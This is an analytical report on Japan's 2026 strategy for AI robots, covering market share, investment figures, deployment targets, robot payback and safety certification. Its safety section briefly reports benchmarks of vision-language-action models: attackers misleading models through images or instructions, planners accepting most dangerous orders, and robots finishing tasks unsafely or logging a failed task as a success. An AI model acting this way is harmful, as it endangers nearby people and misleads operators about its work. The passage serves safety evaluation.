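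AgiBot, the market leader, says it shipped 9,700 humanoids in those six months and had built 20,000 in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Its revenue for the half-year was close to 48 billion yen (300 million dollars), or about 5 million yen per humanoid shipped. That is an upper limit on the average price, since the revenue may include other income.

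This is a better guide to the price of a capable robot than Unitree's small, light R1, which METI's January slides list at 5,900 dollars (about 950,000 yen). But even 5 million yen is close to the bottom of McKinsey's range for the parts alone, so a Japanese maker that paid typical prices for parts could not match it. Selling at a loss probably doesn't fully explain low Chinese prices. Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan (about 9 billion yen), or 21% of its revenue, in the first nine months of 2026.

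Chinese makers are also building for much larger volumes. *Humanoid Robots in 2026* (evidenceengineering) describes a production line in Foshan, run by Leju Robotics and a partner, that finishes a humanoid every 30 minutes and is meant to reach 10,000 a year.

Shipping many robots doesn't prove that they do useful work. Universities use many of Unitree's humanoids for research, and one of AgiBot's performs a tea ceremony at a theme park. American companies have shipped far fewer, but several are testing theirs in workplaces. Figure AI's humanoid loads machines at a BMW plant, and Agility's Digit moves crates for Amazon. Tesla uses its Optimus in its own factories and plans to sell it for 20,000 dollars (3.2 million yen).

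#### Japanese makers

Japan's established robot makers are thriving in their existing business. Orders for the industry rose by 25.7% in 2025 to 1.05 trillion yen (6.5 billion dollars), according to the Japan Robot Association. Its output was worth 945 billion yen, about ten times AgiBot's annual sales if they continued at their first-half rate. Companies such as Fanuc and Yaskawa have the money, customers and service engineers to enter the new market, but no immediate need to risk them. McKinsey thinks many Japanese managers are too cautious, partly because they fear a failed robot would damage their reputation with current customers. Most Japanese humanoid projects are still in research and development.

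Newer companies have more reason to take risks but much less money. The funding figures below come from METI's January slides, which convert dollars at 150 yen.

| Company | Product | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Figure AI (US) | Humanoids | More than 150 billion yen in September 2025; valued at 5.9 trillion yen |
| Unitree (China) | Humanoids and four-legged robots | 20–25 billion yen in June 2025; valued at about 250 billion yen |
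| Mujin (Japan) | Warehouse picking robots | 36.4 billion yen in December 2025; 59.6 billion in total |
| Telexistence (Japan) | Robots for shops and logistics | About 23 billion yen in July 2023; more than 27.5 billion in total |

Figure AI raised at least two and a half times as much in one round as Mujin has in its whole history. But Unitree raised less in its 2025 round than Mujin did, so a lack of capital can't fully explain Japan's lag. Unitree had a product that customers wanted and a supply chain that could build it cheaply. It has since gained access to more capital. People's Daily Online's *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reported that investors could subscribe to Unitree's shares from 10 August.

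Some Japanese robotics companies are still at an early stage. Enactic, a Tokyo startup founded in July 2025, has 17 employees and is developing both robots and the software to train them, according to News On Japan's *Japan Bets on Physical AI*.

### Dependence on Chinese hardware and magnets

The Japanese startup Donut Robotics develops the AI for its humanoid, Cinnamon 2, in-house, while a contractor in China produces the hardware. Final assembly takes place in Japan. As of September 2026, the company planned to lease the robot by the end of the year, with security patrols among the likely first uses, and to make design changes in 2027.

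This is a sensible way for a startup to begin, because Donut can test its software with customers without first paying for a factory. If officials count sales by the seller's nationality, Cinnamon 2 will help Japan reach its 30% target. But it will do little for domestic parts makers, and a Chinese export ban or a dispute with the contractor could stop production.

Buyers face the same choice between price and security of supply. According to METI's April slides, Japanese security firms come under pressure to buy expensive domestic robots for economic security, although most are small and struggle to afford any robots. If the government wants them to pay more for a Japanese machine, it will have to cover some of the difference or accept that they will buy fewer robots.

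Replacing Chinese robots with Japanese ones would still leave Japan dependent on Chinese magnets. Strong, compact motors need permanent magnets containing rare-earth metals. China has about 90% of the world's capacity to make magnets for robot motors, and Japan has 3%. China also mines about 69% of the world's rare earths. Recent changes to its export licences have unsettled supply, and Elon Musk has said that magnet shortages affected production of Optimus.

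Depending on imported magnets is risky because a robot can't be completed if one part is missing. If a 5-million-yen robot needed 50,000 yen of magnets, a doubling of their price would add just 1% to its cost, but an export ban would stop production once stocks ran out. American makers would face the same problem, while Chinese makers could continue production. Japan's investment roadmap lists permanent magnets as one of its 62 items, and another item covers refining metals from ore and recycled material. Progress on these two items may matter as much to robot makers as any robot subsidy.

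### The 10.5 trillion yen

The 10.5 trillion yen (about 65 billion dollars) of public and private investment that the government expects by fiscal 2040 covers spending by suppliers and by customers:

- research, development and factories for AI robots
- the same for reducers, motors, sensors, batteries and other important parts
- AI models for robots, though data centres fall under another heading
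- robots that public bodies buy for disaster response, construction and defence
- robots that companies in other industries buy

With purchases included, 10.5 trillion yen looks small beside the goal of having 10 million AI robots at work in Japan. If customers spent all of it on those robots, they could pay only about 1 million yen for each, roughly the price of an R1, and nothing would be left for factories, parts or AI. Either officials left out most of the purchases, for example because they expect customers to rent, or the two figures are based on different assumptions.

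For the estimate, officials interviewed companies about what they would invest if the government carried out its support plans, so the total already includes the policy's expected effect.

The roadmap doesn't commit any of the 10.5 trillion yen. The largest identifiable public commitment in this field is up to 1 trillion yen for Noetra's AI model, which doesn't fund the building of robots or parts. The rest depends on yearly budgets and company decisions. The economist Toshihiro Nagahama (2026) warned in *Commentary on the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy (June 24, 2026)* that budget officials could weaken the new category for long-term investment. Ministries might hesitate to ask for money, and officials might attach conditions based on past practice. Companies would then lose the predictability they need before building a factory.

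#### How it compares with rivals' spending

Spread over 15 years, 10.5 trillion yen is 0.7 trillion yen (4.3 billion dollars) a year. No rival publishes a total covering the same kinds of spending, so the comparison below gives only a sense of scale.

| Source of money | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, public and private, to fiscal 2040 | 10.5 trillion yen | AI robots, parts, models and purchases |
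| Venture capital worldwide, 2025 | 6.6 trillion yen (40.7 billion dollars) | Robotics companies |
| Tesla, 2024 | 2.5 trillion yen (15.8 billion dollars) | Research and capital investment for the whole company |
| China's state venture fund | 22 trillion yen (138 billion dollars) | AI, robotics and other advanced technologies |
| Nvidia, four years from 2025 | 81 trillion yen (500 billion dollars) | A company-wide plan, not limited to robots |

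In 2025, investors put more than nine times as much into robotics companies as Japan expects to invest in an average year. China's fund is about twice the size of Japan's whole estimate, but only part of it will go to robots. Japan already has factories and skilled suppliers, so it doesn't need to match these sums, but it does need to spend early. If most of the investment came in the late 2030s, Japanese makers would be building factories after competitors had cut their costs through mass production.

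#### Why 144.4 trillion yen is not a sales forecast

The roadmap also gives an economic effect of 144.4 trillion yen (about 895 billion dollars) by fiscal 2040. Officials calculated it with an input-output model, which uses a table of what each industry buys from the others. A robot maker buys motors, the motor maker buys copper, and so on. If *f* is the extra demand and *A* contains each industry's purchases per yen of output, total output rises by

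*f* + *Af* + *A²f* + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*f*

where *I* is the identity matrix, the equivalent of the number 1. If every company spent half its revenue on supplies, 1 yen of extra demand would lead to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 yen of output. The government's calculation then adds a further round, in which households spend their extra income and companies invest more.

The result includes the output of copper refiners and restaurants where factory workers eat. It also counts the same value more than once, since the price of a motor appears in the motor maker's output and again in the robot maker's. It is a total over many years, whereas the 20 trillion yen sales target is for 2040 alone. Models of this kind normally assume that industries can find enough workers and materials to meet any demand, which is doubtful in Japan because the country wants robots to make up for a shortage of workers.

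The estimated effect also rests on a circular argument, because officials fed the model both the investment and the extra production they expect to follow from it. The effect is almost 14 times the investment, compared with 6.5 times for semiconductors in the same roadmap. If each yen of demand led to 2.5 yen of output, for example, officials would have had to start with about 58 trillion yen of demand. Investment supplies only 10.5 trillion of that, so most of the effect would come from assumed production. The model estimates what might happen to the economy if Japanese robots sell well, so it isn't evidence that they will.

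### Complete robots or parts for everyone

Selling complete robots is the direct way to reach the target. At AgiBot's average revenue of about 5 million yen per humanoid, sales of 20 trillion yen would require selling 4 million robots a year. Japan produced 207,004 industrial robots in 2025, so its makers would need to build almost 20 times as many machines, and they barely sell humanoids today. If they charged more, they could sell fewer robots to reach the same revenue, but they would also have fewer customers.

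Supplying parts fits Japan's current strengths better. American robot makers concentrate on AI and can't get all their parts at home, whereas Chinese makers can buy everything from Chinese suppliers. That makes the Americans the most natural customers for Japanese parts, but they still ship very few robots. To get enough volume, Japanese suppliers may have to sell to Chinese robot makers, who are likely to switch when a cheaper Chinese part becomes good enough.

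Analysts disagree about how much parts makers can earn. Bezold and colleagues argue that hardware accounts for most of the value in humanoids. *Japan’s manufacturing sector and the race for physical AI*, from the Institute of Geoeconomics, argues that value is moving to the AI models and that hardware makers will face growing price pressure from China. Both can be right, because parts can make up most of a robot's cost while the company that controls the software makes most of the profit.

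Even great success in parts would not bring in 20 trillion yen. Suppose parts make up half the value of a 60-trillion-yen robot market, and actuators half the value of the parts. If Japanese companies supplied half of the world's actuators, they would earn 7.5 trillion yen, about eight times the output of Japan's whole robot industry in 2025. To earn 20 trillion yen from parts alone, they would need two-thirds of the world market for robot parts. And if officials count robots by the seller's nationality, Japanese parts in foreign companies' robots would not count toward Japan's share.

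The strategy also promotes contract manufacturing. The American company Jabil already builds humanoids for Apptronik, and Japanese factories could do similar work. Japan would get the jobs and much of the income, but a robot sold under an American brand would count as American.

A Japanese company could also buy a foreign maker. SoftBank has announced that it will buy the robotics division of the Swiss company ABB for 5.4 billion dollars (about 870 billion yen). ABB's traditional factory arms don't count toward the target, but its engineers, factories and customers could help SoftBank develop robots that do.

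Parts are the safer business for most Japanese companies, and orders from abroad would lower the cost of the same parts for Japanese robot makers. But those makers also have to build robots that customers choose over Chinese ones. If they don't, Japan could have a large and profitable parts industry and still miss the 30% target by a wide margin.

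## Putting 10 million robots to work by 2040

The government wants about 10 million AI robots at work in Japan by 2040, but its published targets for 2030 add up to only 347,000. Nearly all the growth would have to come in the 2030s, when the ministries hope robots will be able to do delicate work with their fingers. Even if the plan succeeds, sales in Japan would probably provide only a small part of the 20 trillion yen that the government wants Japanese companies to earn from robots.

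### Why makers and buyers wait for each other

The plan is meant to break the deadlock in which high prices keep orders small and small orders keep prices high.

Suppose a Japanese company has built 1,000 robots and each now costs it 10 million yen (62,000 dollars) to make, but customers will pay only 3 million. If the cost falls by 20% every time its total output doubles, the company has to build about 42,000 robots in total before the cost reaches 3 million. Until then it loses money on every sale, roughly 50 billion yen (300 million dollars) in all. Investors, customers or the state have to cover that loss.

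This is about a twentieth of what the state may spend on Noetra's AI model, so breaking the deadlock doesn't look impossibly expensive. But if ten companies in the same position split the orders equally, each would still have costs of about 6 million yen per robot.

Japanese customers can also avoid the wait by importing cheaper Chinese robots. The deployment target covers AI robots in use in Japan, whoever made them, so the government could reach 10 million even if Japanese makers make no progress.

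### The plans of 2015 and 2019

Japan has tried to create this market before. In its New Robot Strategy of 2015, it set a target of 2.4 trillion yen in annual robot sales by 2020. Sales in manufacturing were to double to 1.2 trillion yen, and sales in all other fields were to grow twentyfold, from 60 billion to 1.2 trillion.

Japan fell far short of its 2020 goal. Japanese companies sold 0.86 trillion yen of robots worldwide in 2022, little more than a third of the target. The sales figure and the target don't cover exactly the same categories, but that can't explain such a wide gap. Sales outside manufacturing apparently grew about fivefold, to 0.33 trillion yen, which would be a success by most standards but still missed the plan's target.

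In an April 2023 action plan, NEDO counted more than 30 public-private development projects since 2015 but still found a gap between the robots and what workplaces needed. To help close this gap, the government had put more emphasis in its 2019 plan on "robot-friendly" environments. This means adapting buildings, goods and procedures to robots, for example by installing lifts that a robot can call.

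Besides the shortage of system integrators and weak demand, Japan's Cabinet Secretariat blames a lack of common standards, shared parts and pooled experience.

Price explains only part of the weak demand. In June 2025, METI's robot policy office described how small manufacturers give up on robots. Some ask to automate everything at once and drop the idea when they see the quote. Others buy a system that their staff can't operate, then go back to manual work as soon as the machine stops or the product changes. METI wants local advisers to help with the planning that many customers now leave entirely to system integrators. Officials from the other ministries agreed in April 2026 that small companies need help teaching and running robots as well as paying for them, according to Japan's Cabinet Secretariat.

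The 2026 strategy again includes standards, integrators and adapted workplaces. The main change is that the government is trying to build up production and orders together, so it has set deployment targets for individual industries.

### How the deployment roadmap works

An annex to the strategy contains a plan for each of the original 16 fields. In May the ministries added medicine and the food business, which includes restaurants and food factories, but they have not yet published plans for either. In medicine, they want robots to carry supplies and assist in surgery and drug development.

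The ministries began with what robots can do now. According to Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, wheeled robots work well on flat floors in simple surroundings, but walking robots still have trouble staying stable even there. AI-controlled arms can do only simple jobs and are neither fast nor precise. They mostly grip and let go, and the tasks they do with their fingers are usually ones they can retry after a failure.

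Until about 2030, the ministries will therefore concentrate on robots that patrol and move things. They chose eight tasks that many industries share: outdoor inspection, indoor inspection, outdoor carrying, indoor carrying, cleaning, loading and stacking goods, handling objects, and a combined category of welding, painting and machining.

Each task is supposed to spread from easy workplaces to harder ones. Indoor carrying, for example, starts in factories and warehouses, where a robot moves goods along known routes. Hotels come next, where it also has to use lifts and avoid guests. In a care home it has to bring a meal to a resident's table, so it must move more carefully around frail people and make some use of its hands. Developers should be able to reuse most of the robot at each step and add only what is needed for the new workplace.

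Finger work, such as assembling parts, kneading and picking up objects that vary in shape, comes after about 2030. It requires robots to control their force and deal with many exceptions. This group includes much of the work that employers most want help with. In care, robots are to start with keeping records, serving meals and tidying rooms, and later move on to lifting residents, bathing them and helping them use the toilet. In retail, 61.8% of supermarket companies lack part-time staff for the tills, but robots are to start with restocking and cleaning and take over tills only in the later phase.

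Starting with simple tasks is sensible, because a robot that fails to deliver a towel does little harm. But it means robots will do the easier parts of jobs for the next few years, and employers will still need people for the rest.

### Targets by field

The ministries have published numerical targets for seven of the 18 fields, with construction and building combined.

| Field | 2030 | 2040 | Examples of early tasks | Main obstacle for buyers |
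|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing in small batches | 160,000 | 2.21 million | Carrying parts, welding, painting | Cost of rebuilding production lines |
| Logistics | 80,000 | 1.60 million | Moving, stacking and picking cases | Changing volumes of goods |
| Retail | 70,000 | 1.53 million | Restocking drinks, cleaning floors | High purchase price |
| Care | No target | 700,000 | Records, meals, room cleaning | Fees set by the state |
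| Construction and building | 30,000 | 620,000 | Carrying materials, measuring | Manual work is often cheaper |
| Security | 7,000 | 190,000 | Patrols | Small companies with little capital |
| The other 11 fields | No target | 3.15 million, if the total is 10 million | Inspection, farm work, rescue | Varies |
| Total | 347,000 | About 10 million | | |

The five rows with a 2030 target are the ones where the ministries think companies are already starting to use robots. The annex doesn't include the number of AI robots in use today in any field, so it provides no baseline for measuring progress. The ministries also calculated the targets assuming they will have all the policy resources they need, so the figures are closer to goals than to forecasts.

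Almost a third of the 10 million robots have no published breakdown by field. The 11 fields that share them include farming, hotels, food and medicine, which could use many robots, but also police work and forestry, which probably can't. The target for care robots is higher than the shortage of 570,000 care workers that the ministries expect in 2040, although the robots will start by carrying trays and doing paperwork.

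To grow from 347,000 to 10 million in ten years, the number of AI robots would have to rise by an average of 40% a year. Employers would have to add an average of about 965,000 a year, nearly five times the number of industrial robots that Japan produced in 2025. By 2040, Japan would have roughly one AI robot for every six workers.

How hard it will be to reach 10 million depends on what counts as an AI robot. The annex covers automated diggers on construction sites, welding in factories and drones that inspect power plants, and many of these machines fall outside the 30% target. Employers may meet part of the retail target with small machines that only clean floors. A cheap floor cleaner and a two-armed robot would each count as one robot. The government could therefore come close to 10 million without creating much of a market for the robots covered by the 30% target. Publishing the count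 by type would show whether this had happened.

### How the government plans to create buyers

The ministries plan different kinds of support for trials, large private orders and public purchases. They also want to subsidise factories that mass-produce robots and important parts. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat lists these measures in a one-page policy package but gives no funding amounts for them.

Subsidies for early users of robots will be tied to collecting data, evaluating the robot and improving its AI model. This should prevent some of the waste of earlier plans, in which a trial could end with a demonstration but no product. But a company that only wants a working machine may find these duties a burden, particularly if it has no staff to manage the data.

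**Large private orders.** The government wants big customers to commit to buying robots over several years and offers to reduce their risk, but it hasn't specified how. It could, for example, guarantee a resale price, share the cost of a lease that ends early, or compensate buyers whose robots fall short of the promised performance. Such guarantees would suit logistics, where a warehouse that loses a major client may suddenly need half as many machines. At the ministries' meeting on 27 May 2026, a METI official asked for support that smaller logistics companies could use too, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's minutes.

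A guarantee under which the state bears most of the loss when a robot fails gives customers less reason to choose carefully and makers less reason to improve the product. A payment tied to hours of useful work would be safer than one tied to the purchase.

Security companies mostly rent patrol robots by the month, but public subsidies favour upfront purchases. The ministries plan to adapt the subsidies to monthly contracts. This could also help small shops and care homes, which may be able to afford a monthly fee but not a machine that could be outdated in three years.

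**Government orders.** Public bodies are to act as steady customers for robots in disaster response, construction and defence, and since the May revision also in research. Their plans differ in detail:

- Fire departments will test robots first. Models that prove safe and effective will go into pilot projects and then to more departments.
- The infrastructure ministry plans to buy special machines with physical AI for disaster response and maintenance. It will also review the design and construction standards for public works, because contractors can't easily use robots if the rules assume manual work.
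- The defence ministry wants robots to patrol bases, move supplies in warehouses and search for survivors after earthquakes. It intends to expand research greatly, let the Self-Defense Forces try the robots, and then consider larger purchases.
- The police are looking at sharing robots with other public bodies to save money.

None of these bodies has published how many robots it would buy. If together they bought 10,000 a year at 10 million yen each, they would spend 100 billion yen (620 million dollars) a year, or 0.5% of the 20-trillion-yen sales target. If all those orders went to the company in the earlier example, it would build its 42,000 robots in just over four years. Public orders can therefore make a real difference to one or two makers.

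Government purchases will help less if the robots are too specialised. A fire department needs a machine that survives heat, water and rubble, and a hospital won't pay for those features. Robots for military warehouses and base patrols are much closer to what private customers use. Secrecy also limits how much defence work can help. The ministries plan to give companies abstract scenarios without classified information, so developers may get little of the real operating data that the strategy relies on to improve the AI.

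All this support will also depend increasingly on safety certification, so a late certification system could delay the orders.

### What robots at work have shown so far

There is still little evidence from paying customers, and much of it concerns older kinds of robot. *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a recent trial at Juko Osu Hospital in Nagoya, where a wheeled humanoid called D1 carried dishes on a tray. Serving meals is one of the early care tasks the government hopes robots will do, but a trial alone doesn't establish that the robot saves work. The hospital would also need to know how many trays it delivers in an hour, how often staff have to step in to help it, and whether anyone can go home earlier or care for another patient as a result.

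METI's robot policy office has published an account of Arikawa Seisakusho, a small metal-pressing company in Kanazawa that couldn't find enough workers to run its presses at full capacity. Students visiting the factory also asked why people still did the work by hand. The company installed two collaborative robots, which are designed to work near people, to load parts into an 80-ton press.

Output from pressing rose by 9% and quality became more consistent. The company had hired nobody in the two years before the robots arrived, and it hired seven people in the following three years. It then started a new business designing and making moulds. This is a single success story that METI chose for promotion, and other changes may have helped with hiring, but it fits the earlier studies in which Japanese employers with robots took on more people.

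The Kanazawa robots were conventional machines with a narrow job, so their results provide little evidence about whether a multi-purpose robot could handle changing tasks. But the results suggest that some employers will buy robots to attract staff, a benefit not counted in saved wages.

Security robots provide better evidence of demand, because companies already rent them. But the ministries acknowledge that the industry has no objective measure of how much labour a patrol robot saves. They want to introduce benchmarks for how often a person has to step in, how many real incidents the robot detects and how many false alarms it raises.

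Investors see a wider shift from trials to paid use of robots in manufacturing, logistics and building services, according to Particle.news' *Japan Sets 2040 Physical AI Goal as Robots Move Into Paid Work*. They judge success by how long a robot keeps running and how rarely it needs help. Those are the right measures, but investors in robot companies benefit from describing the market as ready, and a news aggregator's summary of their views is weak evidence of the shift.

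### When a robot pays for itself

Suppose a warehouse operator is considering a mobile robot with an arm. The robot costs 5 million yen, and a system integrator charges another 4 million to install it and connect it to the warehouse's computers. Maintenance and software cost 1 million yen a year. The robot works at half the speed of a person and runs for two shifts a day, or 4,800 hours a year. An employee has to help it four times an hour, for two minutes each time.

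The time it takes to recover the cost is

payback in years = C ÷ (w × H × (s − h) − M)

where C is the initial cost, w the cost of an hour's work, H the hours the robot runs each year, s its speed compared with a person's, h the share of its running time during which somebody has to help, and M its yearly running cost. For w, the example uses METI's figure of 2,702 yen for essential services in 2021.

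The robot does 2,400 hours of human work a year but needs 640 hours of help, so it saves 1,760 hours, worth about 4.8 million yen. After running costs, 3.8 million yen a year is left, and the robot pays for itself in 2.4 years.

| Change from the example | Hours saved per year | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,760 | 2.4 years |
| Robot costs half as much | 1,760 | 1.7 years |
| One shift a day instead of two | 880 | 6.5 years |
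| One shift, and robot costs half as much | 880 | 4.7 years |
| 30% of a person's speed instead of 50% | 800 | 7.7 years |
| Ten calls for help an hour instead of four | 800 | 7.7 years |

Hours of use, speed and reliability matter more here than the price of the robot. Cheaper hardware doesn't reduce the cost of integration or maintenance, and a robot that needed human help 15 times an hour would save no labour. Mass production alone may therefore not attract the buyers the government expects.

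The calculation also shows why a multi-purpose robot could be valuable. A shop that uses this machine only to restock drinks, for three hours a day, would save about 400 hours of work a year. That would barely cover the running costs, so the shop would practically never recover its investment. If the same robot could also clean the floor at night and unpack deliveries in the morning, it might run long enough to pay for itself. Large warehouses don't need this versatility as much because one task can keep a robot busy all day. They will probably be among the first to buy, and many may prefer a cheaper machine built for a single job.

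Actual savings could be lower or higher. An employer saves money only if the freed time adds up to a shift it no longer has to fill. For example, a care worker who gains ten minutes an hour still has to be in the building. But a warehouse that turns away orders for lack of staff may gain much more than the wage from each extra hour of work.

### How much of the 20 trillion yen could come from Japan

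Once 10 million robots are at work and the number stops growing, customers will buy new ones only to replace old ones. If a robot costs 3 million yen and lasts ten years, customers will spend 3 trillion yen (19 billion dollars) a year to replace a million robots. The table shows yearly replacement sales in trillions of yen for other prices and lifetimes.

| Price per robot | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 15 years |
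|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million yen | 2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 million yen | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 million yen | 10 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 10 million yen | 20 | 10 | 6.7 |

Domestic sales would reach 20 trillion yen a year only if every robot cost 10 million yen and wore out in five years, and Japanese companies won every order. Few employers would want robots that expensive and short-lived. The deployment and sales goals are also in tension, since cheap, durable robots are easier to deploy in large numbers but bring in less money per year.

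Sales could be higher in 2040 itself if the fleet were still growing fast. If it grew 40% that year, customers would add nearly 2.9 million robots, worth about 8.6 trillion yen at 3 million yen each. That would still be less than half the target. If the fleet then stopped growing, demand would fall to about a million replacements a year, and makers would have to find foreign customers for their spare capacity or close factories.

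Maintenance and software could add another 3 trillion yen a year, if the government counts them towards the target. This assumes that 10 million robots are in use and that customers pay 10% of a robot's price for maintenance and software every year.

The home market therefore makes little difference to the share Japan needs abroad. Home sales of 3 trillion yen would be 5% of the forecast world market of 60 trillion. If Japanese companies won all of those sales, they would still need 17 trillion yen of the 57 trillion spent abroad, or 30%. If they won half, they would need 32%. At 3 million yen per robot, they would have to sell 5.7 million robots a year to foreign customers to reach 17 trillion yen.

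Japan's goal depends heavily on foreign sales, but its strategy contains very little about exports. It has targets for robots in Japanese shops and warehouses but none for sales by country or region, and none of its four groups of measures is mainly about selling abroad. The closest is the plan for international standards, which could make Japanese robots easier to sell but would also help foreign competitors. The defence ministry hopes that research for both military and civilian use will lead to civilian sales at home and abroad, but it gives no figure.

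Foreign customers also need someone nearby to install the robot, repair it and supply spare parts. Established makers such as Fanuc and Yaskawa could build on the networks they already use to serve factories in many countries. A startup that grows through subsidised orders from Japanese care homes would have to set up its own network from scratch, and the strategy's support for service networks doesn't specifically cover other countries.

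The government implies that early use in Japan will produce better and cheaper robots, which will then sell abroad. This is plausible for the first few years. The 347,000 robots planned for 2030 would be enough for eight companies like the one in the earlier example to cut their costs to 3 million yen per robot, if the orders went to Japanese makers and weren't spread among dozens of them. Makers would also have customers in Japan to show foreign buyers.

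But a robot that suits Japan may not suit other countries. Japanese mobile phones of the 2000s were among the most advanced in the world but sold poorly abroad, partly because companies designed them around domestic networks and services. A care robot built for Japanese record-keeping, narrow corridors and state-set fees could have the same problem. Carrying boxes and cleaning floors are much the same everywhere, so robots for these tasks have a better chance of selling abroad, although Chinese makers will compete for the same customers.

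## Making robots safe to work beside people

Japan has laws to protect workers from robots and to compensate people injured by defective products, but none of them specifies how to show that a robot with a learned model is safe. The government wants to create a safety certificate and make it a condition for subsidies. In July 2026 it was still considering what form the certificate should take, so makers have to rely on general guidance and standards written for more predictable machines.

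### Why a learned robot is harder to certify

Hsu (2026), in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, points out that existing safety frameworks assume predictable machines in controlled surroundings. An engineer certifying a welding robot, for example, can review its whole program, measure the arm's reach and stopping time, and put a fence beyond its reach.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model generates a robot's movements from what the cameras show at that moment, so nobody can list every movement in advance. Testers can try thousands of situations and still miss a dangerous one that differs only in the lighting or the position of a chair. Updates can also create risks, because developers who retrain a model to lift wet boxes may accidentally change how the robot moves near people.

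Testing alone can hardly prove the reliability that engineers expect of safety equipment. A common requirement for the functions that protect people from industrial robots is less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If robots run for *T* hours without a dangerous failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*T* per hour, so showing that robots meet the requirement would take about 3 million failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots working two eight-hour shifts a day would need more than six months to reach that total, and the test would have to start again with every new version of the model.

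### From a broken plate to a safeguard

A robot can also finish its task and still leave someone in danger. Experts at a workshop in August 2026 gave the example of a plate, which is harmless until it breaks into sharp pieces. According to their slides, *フィジカルAIの品質管理* (2026), developers miss this kind of secondary hazard because nobody has compiled a proper list of what a household or care robot must not do.

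Suppose a care home with 50 residents serves meals with a robot much like the one in the Nagoya hospital trial that Udinmwen described. The developers go through the task step by step.

| Step | What could go wrong | Test | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping | The fingers crack the plate | Measure the force on wet and greasy plates | Force limit in the gripper's own controller |
| Carrying | A resident bumps into the tray | Push the tray from different sides | Low speed and a tray with a high rim |
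| Putting down | The plate hangs over the table's edge | Vary the table height and the clutter | Check the position before letting go |
| After a break | The robot drives on and spreads the pieces | Drop plates on purpose | Stop, warn people nearby and call staff |

The last row matters most for a robot trained on recordings, because those recordings probably contain few broken plates. The robot may carry on working after a plate breaks, or serve food on a chipped plate and record the task as a success.

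At one plate per meal, the robot carries 150 plates a day. If it drops one in 10,000, the home will have five or six broken plates a year. To show with 95% confidence that the drop rate is no higher, the robot would have to carry about 30,000 plates in a row without a drop, which would take 200 days. Buying plates that don't break is quicker and cheaper. Safety engineers generally try to remove a hazard first, then add protective devices, and use warnings only for what remains. Unbreakable plates don't prevent burns from hot soup, so the developers still need the other safeguards.

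### Tests of robot models for unsafe behaviour

Most tests of robot models have measured only whether the robot completes its task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) also checks whether it breaks a safety limit on the way. For each limit, the benchmark calculates a margin at every moment of the attempt. If the limit on contact force is 50 newtons and the robot presses with *F* newtons, the margin is

(50 − *F*) ÷ 50

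A force of 80 newtons gives −0.6, and any negative value is a violation, even if the robot then completes the task. In one example, the force exceeded the limit for only one control step, which an average over the whole attempt would have hidden. In another, the robot pushed aside an object unrelated to its task and left it there.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) tests models on 13 categories of hazard in 66 basic scenarios, varying the scene layout, the wording of the instructions and what the robot sees. Even the strongest models often completed tasks unsafely. Weaker models failed more dangerously, so a developer can't assume that a less capable robot will stop when it is confused.

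The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes VLA-Risk, a benchmark that uses 3,784 attempts in 296 scenarios to test whether an attacker can mislead a model through images or instructions. Another benchmark, SafeAgentBench, has 750 tasks involving ten hazards and tests whether the AI that plans a robot's actions refuses dangerous orders. In the published results, the most cautious system rejected only about 10% of detailed dangerous instructions. Those systems are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

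All of this is evidence that unsafe behaviour is common, but it doesn't give an accident rate for a care home. The benchmarks concentrate on difficult situations and run largely in simulation, where a plate usually can't break. They are most useful for comparing a new version of a model with the old one before anyone installs it.

### Building a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a particular use. For the meal robot, the main claim might be that it won't seriously injure anyone while serving food in this care home. The makers could support the claim in four steps:

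1. They define where the robot may go, what it may carry and who may be nearby.
2. They list the hazards, including secondary ones such as broken plates, and choose safeguards.
3. They show that a separate conventional system keeps speed and force within limits, whatever the learned model does.
4. They test the model for the dangers that this system can't detect, and record what happens after installation.

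The third step makes certification realistic. The learned model proposes a movement, and a simple program on separate hardware checks it against fixed limits. If the movement is too fast or a person is too close, the program slows the robot or switches to a basic, predictable controller. Engineers call this a Simplex architecture, and the workshop experts list it as one possible safeguard. An assessor can examine the simple program line by line and doesn't have to repeat that work when the model changes.

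Strict limits can make the robot useless, however. Industrial engineers calculate roughly how far a robot must stay from a person with

*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *d*ₛ

where *v*ₕ is the person's speed, usually taken as 1.6 metres per second, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed, *t*ᵣ its reaction time, *t*ₛ its braking time and *d*ₛ its braking distance. A robot that moves at 0.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at one metre per second squared has to keep about 1.3 metres away. In a corridor 1.8 metres wide, a robot 60 centimetres across would have to stop whenever someone passed. At 0.2 metres per second the distance falls to 0.7 metres, just enough for a slim person to squeeze by, but the robot would then take more than three minutes to travel 40 metres.

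The alternative is to let the robot touch people, but only gently. The usual limit for steady force on the chest is 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms. Researchers derived such limits from pain tests on healthy adults, so a frail 90-year-old would need lower ones.

A wheeled robot can stop safely by cutting power to its motors, but a two-legged humanoid that does so falls over, possibly onto someone. Its emergency stop has to keep the balance controller running or make the robot sit down safely, so much more of its software has to be reliable.

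Speed and force limits don't stop a robot from bringing peanuts to a resident with an allergy. Makers need test results for mistakes like this, and staff should check the robot's work where a mistake could be serious. After each update, makers should repeat a fixed set of tests that covers every earlier accident, and be ready to restore the previous version.

### The rules that already apply

Japan's workplace safety rules require employers to put up a fence or take equivalent measures if contact with an industrial robot could endanger workers. The legal definition of an industrial robot depends on how the machine works, so it may include a robot arm in a hospital. It excludes robots whose motors are all rated at 80 watts or less. Since a clarification in December 2013, employers have been able to omit the fence if a risk assessment shows that the danger is gone, or if the robot and its installation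 meet the international standard. These rules protect workers but not residents, patients or customers.

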